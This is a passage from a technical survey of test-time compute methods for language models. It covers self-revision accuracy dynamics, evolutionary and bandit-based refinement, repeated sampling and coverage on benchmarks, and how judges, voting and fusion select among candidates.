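$$\sum_i\pi_i(1-\theta_i)(\bar\theta_{-i}-\theta_i)>0,$$

where $\bar\theta_{-i}$ is the average success rate of the approaches other than $i$. The weight $\pi_i(1-\theta_i)$ is the probability of picking approach $i$ and failing with it.

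Suppose there are two approaches, one that works half the time and one that never works, and a language model picks the working approach 60% of the time. After a failure, the probability that it was using the working approach drops to 43%, so it should switch. Staying would be better only if it picked the working approach more than two thirds of the time. Choraria and colleagues did not test this theoretical model, because it is hard to tell whether a language model that writes "wait" has changed its approach.

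A failed attempt is more useful if it shows where the attempt went wrong. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and at each step the model chooses correctly between two options half the time. A fresh attempt succeeds about once in a million. If each failure reveals the first wrong step, the model can rule out the option it chose there, and it needs at most 21 attempts.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves a general version. In its model, each time the solver marks a step as wrong, the probability of taking that step again falls by a constant factor relative to the alternatives. If the solver identifies the earliest error with some fixed probability, even if this takes several encounters with the error, the number of attempts needed grows polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas with independent sampling it can grow exponentially.

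The advantage disappears if the solver detects only late errors. In the 20-step proof, it could spend more than a thousand attempts ruling out different endings without improving its chance of getting the first step right. A failed unit test often has the same limitation, since it shows that a program's output is wrong but not which decision made it wrong.

Wolf and colleagues also show that encouragement is riskier than criticism, because raising the probability of a wrong step that the solver believes is right always lowers the chance of a correct solution.

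### When revision loses correct answers

Proposition 1 presumes that a search keeps a correct candidate once it has one. If no reliable check protects correct answers, revision can also spoil them. Let $p$ now be the accuracy before revision, $r$ the fraction of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $d$ the fraction of correct answers that it damages. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* gives the accounting identity

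$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-p)\,r-p\,d.$$

Revision therefore raises accuracy when $p$ is below $r/(r+d)$ and lowers it when $p$ is above. With $r=0.2$ and $d=0.1$, this threshold is about 67%. If $p=0.8$, revision corrects 4% of all answers and damages 8%, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. Revision is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to damage a correct one, but there are four times as many correct answers to damage.

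If a model ignored its first answer and drew a fresh one, $r$ would equal $p$, $d$ would equal $1-p$, and the average change would be zero. Without a check, revision can help only if it uses the earlier answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, follow the identity over many rounds. If $r$ and $d$ stay constant, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

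$$p_t=\frac{r}{r+d}+(1-r-d)^t\left(p_0-\frac{r}{r+d}\right).$$

The threshold is thus also the level that accuracy approaches, from above or below. With the same $r$ and $d$ as before:

| Revisions | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Yang and colleagues tested this on eight models and eight datasets by repeating each question and showing the model only its latest answer. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds. The match is a little surprising because questions differ in difficulty, so models should correct the easier mistakes first, leaving harder ones and lowering the average $r$.

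With an exact verifier, the search can keep every answer that passes, so $d$ is zero. Accuracy then cannot fall, and it approaches 100% if $r$ stays above zero on every problem. The remaining question is whether revising a wrong answer succeeds more often than drawing a fresh candidate for the same problem. Once a loop reaches one of the fixed points that Bilal and colleagues describe, $r$ and $d$ are both zero and only a fresh candidate can help.

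### How selection narrows a population

An evolutionary search uses scores to choose which candidates to refine, and doing this repeatedly concentrates its population. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simplified search that creates no new candidates. The search starts with a large, evenly spread population and resamples it each round, copying a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta h}$, where $h$ is the candidate's score (lower is better) and $\beta$ is the selection pressure.

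Each round multiplies a candidate's expected share by $e^{-\beta h}$ and by a constant that is the same for all candidates. After $n$ rounds, the distribution is therefore proportional to

$$\left(e^{-\beta h}\right)^n=e^{-n\beta h}.$$

Doubling the number of rounds has the same effect as doubling the selection pressure, so even mild pressure has a severe effect in a long search. Take two equally common families of candidates whose scores differ by 0.1, with $\beta=1$. Each round multiplies the ratio of the worse family to the better one by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. After 50 rounds the ratio is $e^{-5}$, and the worse family's share is under 1%. In a population of 20, its expected size falls below one member by round 30, and selection cannot bring back a family that has died out. Many systems keep only the top scorers, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$.

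New candidates work against this. *Equilibrium and Competition in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a general model of replicating sequences, that the ratio of a fitter type to a weaker one grows exponentially if the fitness gap outweighs the inflow into the weaker type. In the example, if 1% of the leading family turns into members of the rival family in each round, the rival's share levels off at about a tenth. However, a language model may produce far fewer rival members than this if its prompt contains only parents from the leading family.

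The loss matters because a score measures how good a candidate is now, while the value of refining it depends on how good it could become. Suppose that the worse family starts 0.1 behind but closes the gap by 0.01 per round, while the better family has stopped improving. After ten rounds the two are level. With $\beta=1$, the family that started behind still makes up 37% of the population and can go on to overtake the other. With $\beta=10$, it makes up only 0.4%, so a population of 20 has very probably lost it.

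In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch in coding agents that rewrite their own code. They compared the scores that two earlier systems used to choose which agent to modify with the later success of that agent's descendants, and found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44. Some weaker agents had more successful descendants than some high-scoring ones.

Weaker selection would keep more of these weak starting candidates, but it would also spend more refinements on candidates that never improve. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues propose EvoDiverse, which runs two populations in parallel, one under strong selection and one under weak selection, and exchanges candidates between them.

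### Refinement as a bandit problem

Another response is to stop refining a high-scoring hypothesis after repeated failures. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, derive such a rule from *bandit problems*, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines, or *arms*, with unknown average payouts. Each pull can earn a reward and gives the player information about that arm.

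In their method, REx, each program is an arm. Pulling an arm means asking the model to refine that program, and the reward is 1 if the new program meets the whole specification and 0 otherwise. An unsuccessful refinement still produces a program, which becomes a new arm, so the number of arms grows throughout the search.

REx chooses by *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's chance of reward, draws one random value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest value. The chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability, under the current distributions, that it is the best arm. REx still occasionally tries arms with poor records, and it tries arms with few pulls more often because their distributions are wide.

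For a program that passes a fraction $h$ of the tests and that REx has refined $n$ times without success, the distribution is

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(1+Ch,\;1+C(1-h)+n\big),$$

with mean $(1+Ch)/(2+C+n)$. Here a higher $h$ is better, and a larger constant $C$ makes the search greedier. With $C=10$, a program that passes 90% of the tests starts with a mean of 0.83, and one that passes 60% starts with 0.58. REx picks the weaker program over the stronger one about 7% of the time at first. After six failed refinements of the stronger program, its mean is 0.56 and the weaker one has become the better bet.

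REx treats writing a program from scratch as one more arm, equivalent to refining an empty program. This arm's mean starts at 0.5 and falls to $1/(2+n)$ after $n$ draws. The same rule therefore determines both breadth and depth, without fixing in advance how much effort goes to exploration. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, REx generally needed fewer model calls than fixed strategies.

The rule keeps a separate distribution for each program, even for near-copies, so a slightly reworded version of a program that has failed six times starts with $n=0$ and a mean of 0.83. A search that has produced twenty such versions could use over a hundred refinements on one bad idea before all their means fell below that of the weaker program.

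The Huxley-Gödel Machine partly fixes this. It also uses Thompson sampling, but it rates an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants. An agent with modest results of its own can therefore rate well if its descendants succeed, while a lineage that stops improving lowers the rating of the agent that started it. A new descendant still starts with no test results of its own.

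Other methods change the arms or the information used to choose between them. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) uses Thompson sampling at each node of a search tree to choose between generating a new answer and continuing from an existing one. Reaching a deep node requires choosing to continue many times in a row, so the probability of doing so falls roughly geometrically with depth. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) observes that such rules use only scores and search statistics. Its method, CodeTriage, learns to predict from the content of a proposed repair whether it is worth pursuing, and could in principle detect that the repair has been tried before.

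### Test feedback as approximate Thompson sampling

REx runs its bandit rule outside the model. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that a model does something similar by itself when its prompt contains its earlier attempts and their test results. Pretraining code often records a task, some failed attempts and an eventual solution, for example in a software project's history. A model trained to predict such records learns the probability that each program is the solution, given the task and the failures so far. Sampling from that distribution is Thompson sampling, because it picks each program with the probability that it is the best one.

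If the argument holds, known results about Thompson sampling apply. *Regret* is the total reward lost over $T$ attempts compared with choosing the best program every time. Menet and colleagues bound its expected value by

$$c\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}+T\Delta,$$

where $c$ depends on the number of possible programs and tests, and $\Gamma_T$ measures the uncertainty that running tests can reduce. If $\Gamma_T$ levels off, the first term shrinks towards zero per attempt. The second does not, because $\Delta$ is the loss due to ambiguity in the task description, like the ambiguity that left three rules tied in the list puzzle.

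Menet and colleagues estimated $\Delta$ by comparing a model given feedback from the true tests with the same model given feedback from tests it had written. After ten rounds with Qwen3-235B, the gap was 31 percentage points on one set of programming tasks, 16 on another, and about zero on a third, where the task descriptions usually include worked examples. Two other models gained almost nothing from their own tests, which were often wrong.

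The argument assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of solutions given failures, and that the part of the reward that tests reveal is independent of the rest. Menet and colleagues accept that pretraining only encourages approximate Thompson sampling, and they describe their bound as a qualitative account of how models behave. The bound also averages over the model's own prior beliefs. If the model gives the right program almost no probability, even perfect Thompson sampling will hardly ever try it.

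Such beliefs could come from the training records. Software histories contain many small repairs, so a model trained on them might assign a high probability to solutions close to the latest attempt. It would then keep proposing minor variations after a failure, which would be rational given its beliefs.

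## Experiments that draw ever more independent samples

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how much coverage rises on five sets of problems as a model draws more samples. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems stated in words, and a sample counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference. The other three sets have automatic checks. MiniF2F-MATH uses the proof checker Lean, and CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (real issues in software projects) use tests.

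Two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered each problem in the first four sets 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a long exchange with tools for reading and editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per issue.

Coverage kept rising on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a much weaker model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 samples.

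The power law described earlier, which reflects the spread of difficulty across problems, fitted most of these curves, but not the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Within a model family, the curves had nearly the same shape when the number of samples was plotted on a logarithmic scale, and differed mainly by a horizontal shift. So if a small model needs ten times as many samples as a larger one to reach 30% coverage, it should also need about ten times as many to reach 60%.

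Whether the smaller model uses compute more efficiently depends on the task. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the 8B Llama model always reached higher coverage than the 70B model on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the 70B model was almost always ahead on CodeContests.

### From coverage to submitted answers

Coverage is an upper limit on the share of problems for which a system would submit a correct answer. With Lean or a good test suite, a system can find the correct sample. For word problems it needs another way to choose, and Brown and colleagues tried three: majority voting, picking the sample that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, using the method that gained most from extra samples.

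| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Accuracy of the selected answers | 40.50% | 41.41% |
| Implied conversion | 49% | 42% |

With a hundred times as many samples, the samples included a correct answer for about 20 more of the 128 test problems, and the final answer was correct on about one more.

With many samples, voting settles on the model's most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but this one rarely did. The problem persists with newer models. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found the same widening gap with a recent method in which a model compares its own answers in pairs.

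### Lucky answers and weak tests

Coverage can also overstate what a model is able to solve. If a benchmark's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random will hit the right answer 0.1% of the time with one guess, about 10% of the time with 100 guesses, and almost always with 10,000.

MATH answers are not that easy to guess, but coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess would have to be a whole working program, every Pythia model stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues speculate that Pythia had seen too little code. That may well be part of the reason, but guessing would produce the same contrast between the two benchmarks.

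They did check a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read 105 of its chains of reasoning that had reached the correct answer on GSM8K, and found over 90% of them valid. On the five hardest problems in the check, which the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid. This is fairly reassuring about GSM8K. It is less informative about the gains on MATH beyond 100 samples, which come mostly from problems that the model gets right less than about 1% of the time. Correct answers reached through invalid reasoning could make up a much larger share of the successes there.

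Three of the remaining chains belonged to a GSM8K problem with a wrong reference answer. The 8B model gave the wrong answer in some of its samples and so got credit for the problem. The 70B model never gave it in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it was marked as failing.

Weak tests inflate coverage in the same way. If a check accepts wrong candidates with probability $f$, measured coverage follows the usual formula with $p+(1-p)f$ in place of $p$. If $f$ were only 0.1%, a problem the model can never solve would still count as solved 63% of the time after 1,000 samples.

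Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass or fail the same code on different runs, so drawing more samples also gave incorrect code more chances to pass. Excluding those problems changed the results little. Tests can also reject correct code. On 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues examined, solutions that the dataset lists as correct failed the dataset's own tests.

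### Sampling ideas before programs

All these experiments sampled whole answers. *Hypothesis Search*, the 2023 method behind the list puzzle, samples ideas first and programs second. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 problems from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They used GPT-4 for every step:

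1. Write 64 hypotheses about the rule in plain language.
2. Condense them into eight.
3. Write eight programs for each of the eight, making 64 in all.
4. Test the programs on the example pairs, with up to three rounds of the revision loop described earlier.

The full method solved 30% of the problems. GPT-4 solved 17% when it predicted the output grid directly, and 23% when it wrote 64 programs without stating hypotheses first. These methods did not use equal compute, because the full method can make up to 192 revisions in addition to its 64 programs.

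Human annotators judged that the 64 hypotheses included a correct one on only 49 of the 100 problems. When a person picked out the correct hypothesis, GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 33 of those 49 problems. So about half the problems failed because none of the hypotheses was correct, and another 16 failed because GPT-4 could not turn the correct hypothesis into code. Hypotheses written by people raised the score only to 45%.

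Choosing among finished programs was hardly difficult. Unlike the rules in the list puzzle, programs that fit all the examples almost always gave the right output on the new grid, perhaps because a wrong rule rarely reproduces several whole grids by accident.

ARC is no longer hard for leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It lists the model at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Scores on the games depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

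Writing and testing programs remains useful for smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system in which independent agents write and test programs. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with an open model on limited hardware.

### Gaps between one attempt and five

Leading models still fail some attempts at tasks that they complete on others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent up to eight hours for each of its difficult command-line tasks. Buvanesh and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which coverage rises between one attempt and five by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

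These averages reveal something about individual tasks. If a model completes a task with probability $p$, five independent attempts raise coverage on it by

$$1-(1-p)^5-p,$$

which is largest when $p$ is about one third and never exceeds 53.5 points. An average gain of 13.0 points therefore means that Astra's success was a matter of chance on roughly a quarter of the tasks or more. For Fable the share is at least about two fifths. A smaller gap does not by itself indicate a better model, since tasks that a model always fails add as little to it as tasks that it always completes.

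Someone using these agents for real work would have five finished attempts and no official check for choosing among them. Part of the gap may also be noise. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 19 tasks because of flaky behaviour or misspecification, and they report that the remaining errors are mostly refusals and runs that exceed the output length limit. There is still plenty of room for improvement in any case, since the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

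### A small model with eight attempts

If failures are often a matter of chance, several attempts by a small model might replace one attempt by a large one. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested this in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* with Qwen2.5-Coder models of several sizes on four sets of programming tasks. Their system runs each candidate program on visible tests and returns the passing one with the highest average log-probability per token. Hidden tests then determine whether that program is correct, so the results are accuracies of submitted programs, not coverage.

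| Benchmark | 32B, one attempt | 7B, eight attempts | Speed advantage of 7B | Energy advantage of 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 77.8% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 89.4% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1% | 27.5% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 62.7% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

The 7B model also needed about 4.3 times less memory, but the 32B model made only one attempt, so it got no benefit from the visible tests. The experiment shows that testing several attempts can make up for a model's smaller size, but not that the smaller model is the better one to sample from. Eight attempts by a 14B model were more accurate than eight by the 7B model on all four benchmarks, although on BigCodeBench the 14B model's eight attempts took longer than the 32B model's single attempt.

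The substitution works where the small model is less reliable but can still find the same solutions. On BigCodeBench, the 32B model was 8.7 points ahead on a single attempt but only 1.4 points ahead in the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts. On LiveCodeBench it was still 5.7 points ahead after 50 attempts, so the smaller model could not practically solve some of the tasks that the larger one could.

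Compression did less damage of this kind. Galanti and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights to a version with one-bit weights. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2 to 8.3 points in the one-bit version, but coverage at 50 attempts changed by at most 1.5 points, and two to four tested attempts recovered the loss.

All of this relies on good tests. When a compressed 7B model had to write its own tests, 50 attempts on BigCodeBench gave 53.5%, compared with 67.9% using the visible tests. Many correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on the generated tests, so those results alone could not separate them. On LiveCodeBench the candidates themselves were often the problem, since 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of tasks.

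### What the samples cost

The 7B model can make eight attempts in less time than the 32B model needs for one partly because attempts can share work. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but one reading can serve many answers at once. In a simplified model that Galanti and colleagues use, one step for a batch of $B$ answers takes

$$\max\left\{\frac{wP}{m},\;\frac{2BP}{a}\right\}$$

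seconds. Here $P$ is the number of weights, $w$ the bytes per weight, $m$ the bytes the chip can read per second, and $a$ the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time for reading and does not depend on $B$. It is the larger of the two until $B$ reaches $wa/2m$, which is about 295 for an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit weights. Up to that point, extra answers cost no extra time in this model.

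In practice, extra attempts take some extra time. On MBPP+, eight attempts by the 7B model took 1.73 times as long as one and brought 93% of the accuracy gain that 50 attempts would bring.

The saving disappears if the answers do not share a batch. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, had two small models produce eight answers to each GSM8K question and varied only how they grouped the answers into batches. The table compares each arrangement with a single batch of eight. Latency is the 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest queries.

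| Arrangement | Energy | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of eight | 1 | 1 |
| Two batches of four | 1.63–1.66 | 1.81–1.97 |
| Four batches of two | 2.71–2.86 | 3.21–3.57 |
| Eight single answers | 4.64–4.86 | 5.77–6.12 |

Going from one answer to eight within one batch roughly doubled the energy per question for Phi-3-mini and raised it by about 64% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Majority voting over the eight answers raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 51.4% to 69.8%.

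These ratios come from graphics chips that served one question at a time. In a busy data centre, other users' requests already fill the batch, so each extra sample adds closer to the full computing time of a separate request. The type of chip matters too. When Galanti and colleagues ran four attempts on two Apple computers, the one-bit model was slower than its uncompressed parent on an M3 Max but about 1.6 times faster on an M5 Pro.

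Revisions in a chain cannot share a batch, so unless several chains run side by side, eight revisions take about as much energy and time as eight single answers, and probably more as the prompt grows. An experiment that allows eight calls each for sampling and refinement may therefore use several times as much energy and time on refinement as on sampling.

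## Experiments that keep the candidates fixed and change how one is chosen

If one system beats another, it may have drawn better candidates or chosen better among them. To separate the two, researchers can run a replay, in which they save the candidates for each problem, apply several selection rules to the same saved pool, and grade what each rule returns. Success is coverage times conversion, and coverage is the same for every rule, so any difference in success comes from conversion. Replays are also less noisy than fresh runs, because luck in drawing candidates is the same for every rule. Researchers still have to report what each rule costs, since the money saved by using a cheaper rule could pay for more candidates.

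### Three answers and a judge

SELF-POT, the benchmark that *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* introduced in October 2026, includes such replays. Its 350 tasks are 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. The researchers sealed this set before trying any method, and they counted every model call each method made, including calls that only judged or criticized. They tested five low-cost models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5), with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 as a stronger reference.

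In one method, a model writes three answers, then reads them all and picks the best. Compared with a single attempt, this raised accuracy in mathematics by 4.0 percentage points on average, but lowered it in programming by 8.6 points. The replays show why accuracy fell in programming. Every row of the table except the first uses the same saved programs, from five models on 100 problems each.

| Selection rule | Correct submissions out of 500 |
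|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 419 |
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty program if it returns none | 437 |
| Public examples, first two programs only | 448 |
| Public examples, all three programs | 453 |
| Perfect choice | 457 |

The public-examples rule keeps the program that reproduces the most input-output pairs given with the problem. If programs tie, it keeps the earlier one.

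With the model judge, 81 pools that contained a correct program led to a failed submission. In 64 of these, the judging stage returned no valid choice, and in one more the judge picked an empty program. Submitting the first non-empty program in such cases recovered 61 correct submissions at no extra cost, which turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain. Most of the loss therefore came from mishandling failed calls rather than from poor judgments by the models.

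Selecting programs with the judge worked less well than selecting them with the public examples. The choice could matter only in the 98 pools that contained both correct and incorrect programs. Using the judge with the fallback gave a correct program in 78 of these pools, and using the public examples gave one in 94, including all 78. The judge could have run the same examples itself. Leaving out the judge also saved between 12% and 49% of the cost, depending on the model.

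Using a judge to break ties gave 452 correct submissions, one fewer than taking the earliest program. The best programs tied on the public examples in 465 of the 498 saved pools, but the tied programs were all correct in 426 of those pools and all wrong in 26, so the choice between them could change the result in only 13.

Mathematics problems come with no examples to run, so the alternative to the judge was a majority vote among the three answers. Of 292 complete pools, 209 contained a correct answer. The judge with the fallback submitted 186 correct answers and voting submitted 182. Only the judge was correct on ten pools and only voting was correct on six, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less. Flash's judge chose a correct answer in 52 of 54 opportunities, while Qwen3-Next's did so in only 30 of 38 and made a wrong choice in the other eight.

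The benchmark counts every cost, so it also shows when a different model would be better value. In mathematics, Flash with three answers and a judge solved 52 of 60 problems at 17.6 cents each, while Opus 5.5 with single answers solved 57 at 10.3 cents each. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single attempt at 1.3 cents each, so extra candidates could have solved at most one more.

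### Revising instead of choosing

Only Flash and Qwen3-Next had large enough context windows for SELF-POT's revision method. This method is one round of Self-Refine that keeps the answer if it passes the model's critique. In 320 attempts at mathematics and programming problems, revision corrected 2 of the 68 wrong answers and made 2 of the 252 right answers wrong, so the gain and loss in the revision identity cancelled out.

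Even these four changes overstate what revision did, because only one recovery was a real repair and only one loss was a real mistake. The other recovery replaced an answer that the length limit had cut off. The other loss occurred because the critique used up its token allowance and the software then threw away a correct program.

On the app workflows, Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks without reviews and 55 when it reviewed its progress after every two steps. These were separate runs, so they do not show whether the reviews ruined attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A replay could not show this either, because an agent's actions change its environment and the result of a plan it never carried out is unknown.

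### Why repeated judging levels off

A system could ask its judge again and average the scores. Buvanesh and colleagues worked out how far this can go. Take one correct and one incorrect candidate from the same pool. Let $Z$ be 1 if the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high as the correct one, and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that $Z=1$. Since $Z$ is always 0 or 1, $Z^2=Z$, and therefore

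$$p=\mathbb E[Z]=\mathbb E[Z^2]=(\mathbb E[Z])^2+\mathrm{Var}(Z)=p^2+p(1-p).$$

Averaging over every pair of an incorrect candidate $i$ and a correct candidate $j$ gives the expected *ranking error*:

$$\mathbb E[\text{ranking error}]=\frac{1}{|C^+|\,|C^-|}\sum_{i\in C^-}\sum_{j\in C^+}\left[p_{ij}^2+p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\right],$$

where $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the sets of correct and incorrect candidates. The first term is the squared bias, since the ideal value of $p$ is zero. The second is the variance, which is large when the order of the pair changes from one run to the next. If the judge misranks a pair half the time, the two terms are equal. If it misranks the pair 95% of the time, the squared bias is 0.90 and the variance only 0.05.

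Now suppose the judge's scores contain random noise. In the next table, the noise in the difference between two scores is normally distributed, and the expected scores differ by half the standard deviation of that noise. The correct candidate has the higher expected score in the middle column and the lower one in the last column.

| Judgments averaged | Chance of misranking, correct candidate favoured | Chance of misranking, incorrect candidate favoured |
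|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 16 | 2% | 98% |

Averaging repeated scores from one judge removes the noise and leaves the difference in the candidates' expected scores. If the judge gives the worse candidate a higher score on average, more judging makes it choose that candidate more consistently. Repeated verdicts are therefore useful at first, though less so than independent checks, but eventually they add no more than rerunning the same unit tests.

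"Bias" in this sense includes more than systematic error. It also falls at first, because averaging lowers $p$ for pairs like the one in the middle column. The bias that remains after many rounds comes mainly from pairs like the one in the last column.

One competition problem shows how such a pair arises. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations, and the answer is 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B gave this answer in 45 of 128 solutions. In 67 others it gave 576, because it assumed without justification that all three numbers were greater than 1. Majority voting therefore picks the wrong answer. The model scored one of the wrong solutions by itself twenty times and gave it full marks nineteen times. When it scored the same solution alongside three random others, it gave that solution 1 or 2 out of 10 in seventeen of twenty trials. In one of those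 comparisons, a competing answer of 1/576 led the model to check whether the numbers had to be greater than 1.

### Scoring in random groups

SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, makes such comparisons routine:

1. Shuffle the candidates and divide them into groups of four.
2. Have the model score the four candidates of each group together in one call.
3. Shuffle again and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
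4. Average each candidate's scores and return the candidate with the highest average.

One round for 128 candidates takes 32 calls, while scoring each candidate separately takes 128. Because the groups are random, each candidate is also compared with different competitors in each round.

In tests of SCORPIO, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each judged 128 of their own solutions per problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. The tests compared SCORPIO with scoring each solution separately and with V1, a tournament that pairs candidates with similar scores. In mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the stronger alternative's. In programming, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. V1 had lower bias there, but its comparisons between similarly scored candidates gave less consistent results.

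Across the six combinations of model and task, SCORPIO levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128 on average. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds, the variance still fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By the twentieth round, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that it would make up at least 91% with unlimited rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, also levelled off about 9 points below pass@8 when given eight attempts per task on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

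Changing the judge can improve selection when adding more rounds cannot. When GPT-OSS-20B scored Qwen3.5-4B's solutions instead of Qwen scoring its own, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. Part of this gain comes from GPT-OSS-20B being the more capable model. But another judge, Gemma-4-E4B, had about as much bias as Qwen in programming and still disagreed with it on 13.9% of pairs, so two judges of similar quality can make different mistakes. Combining such judges might therefore remove errors that remain when one judge repeats its evaluations.

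The scores can also guide the generation of new candidates. When GPT-OSS-20B used SCORPIO to prune partial solutions in a tree search, its best programming accuracy was 10 points higher than with the strongest alternative, but there was no such gain on an easier mathematics set.

Buvanesh and colleagues also tried SCORPIO with recursive aggregation, in which a model repeatedly reads random subsets of a pool of candidates and writes a new pool from them. Without scoring, enlarging the pool from 8 to 128 candidates lowered final accuracy in programming by 6 points, despite using about sixteen times the compute. On one problem, 5.8% of the first answers included calls to unavailable tools, and this share grew to 40% by the last round because the model kept copying such calls from earlier answers. When SCORPIO removed the lower-scoring half of the pool after every round, these answers almost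 vanished and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. With this filter, larger pools improved accuracy.

### Choosing or combining when nothing can be checked exactly

Candidate legal memos can't be scored with hidden tests or chosen by a majority vote on the final answer. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, and compares ways of using test-time compute on such open-ended tasks. Its framework divides compute into exploration, which produces the pool of candidates, and exploitation, which turns the pool into an answer. The framework comes from *Test-time scaling in the wild: Why exploitation, not exploration, is the bottleneck* (Romano, Raj and colleagues, 2026).

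Chen and colleagues found that the best candidate in the pool improved steadily with more samples. But the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with true quality, so their choices were close to random however many samples were drawn. Selection by reward model recovered about 15% of the difference in quality between an average candidate and the best one. Fusion, in which the model reads the candidates and writes a new answer from them, recovered about 40%.

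The 40% may be an underestimate. A model's grades for long documents are probably noisy, so part of the best candidate's lead is probably due to lucky grading, and no method could recover that part.

Fusion with three candidates and one synthesis call raised the Thomson model's scores by 1.4 to 8.8 points on eight groups of benchmarks. Doubling the budget left scores flat or lower on four of the five groups tested, which Chen and colleagues take as further evidence that exploitation is the bottleneck. Training mattered more than Fusion or the larger budget. On four groups, the Thomson model averaged 71.9 with single answers, while the open model it was trained from averaged 71.2 with Fusion, using roughly four times the compute.

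A model that reads candidate solutions before answering may combine them, copy one, or ignore them and solve the problem afresh. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compared synthesis, where a small model, Qwen3-4B, answers after reading four candidates, with a fresh attempt by the same model on 60 competition mathematics problems. The results depended on how many of the four candidates were correct.

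| Correct candidates | Answer after reading the candidates | Fresh attempt | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
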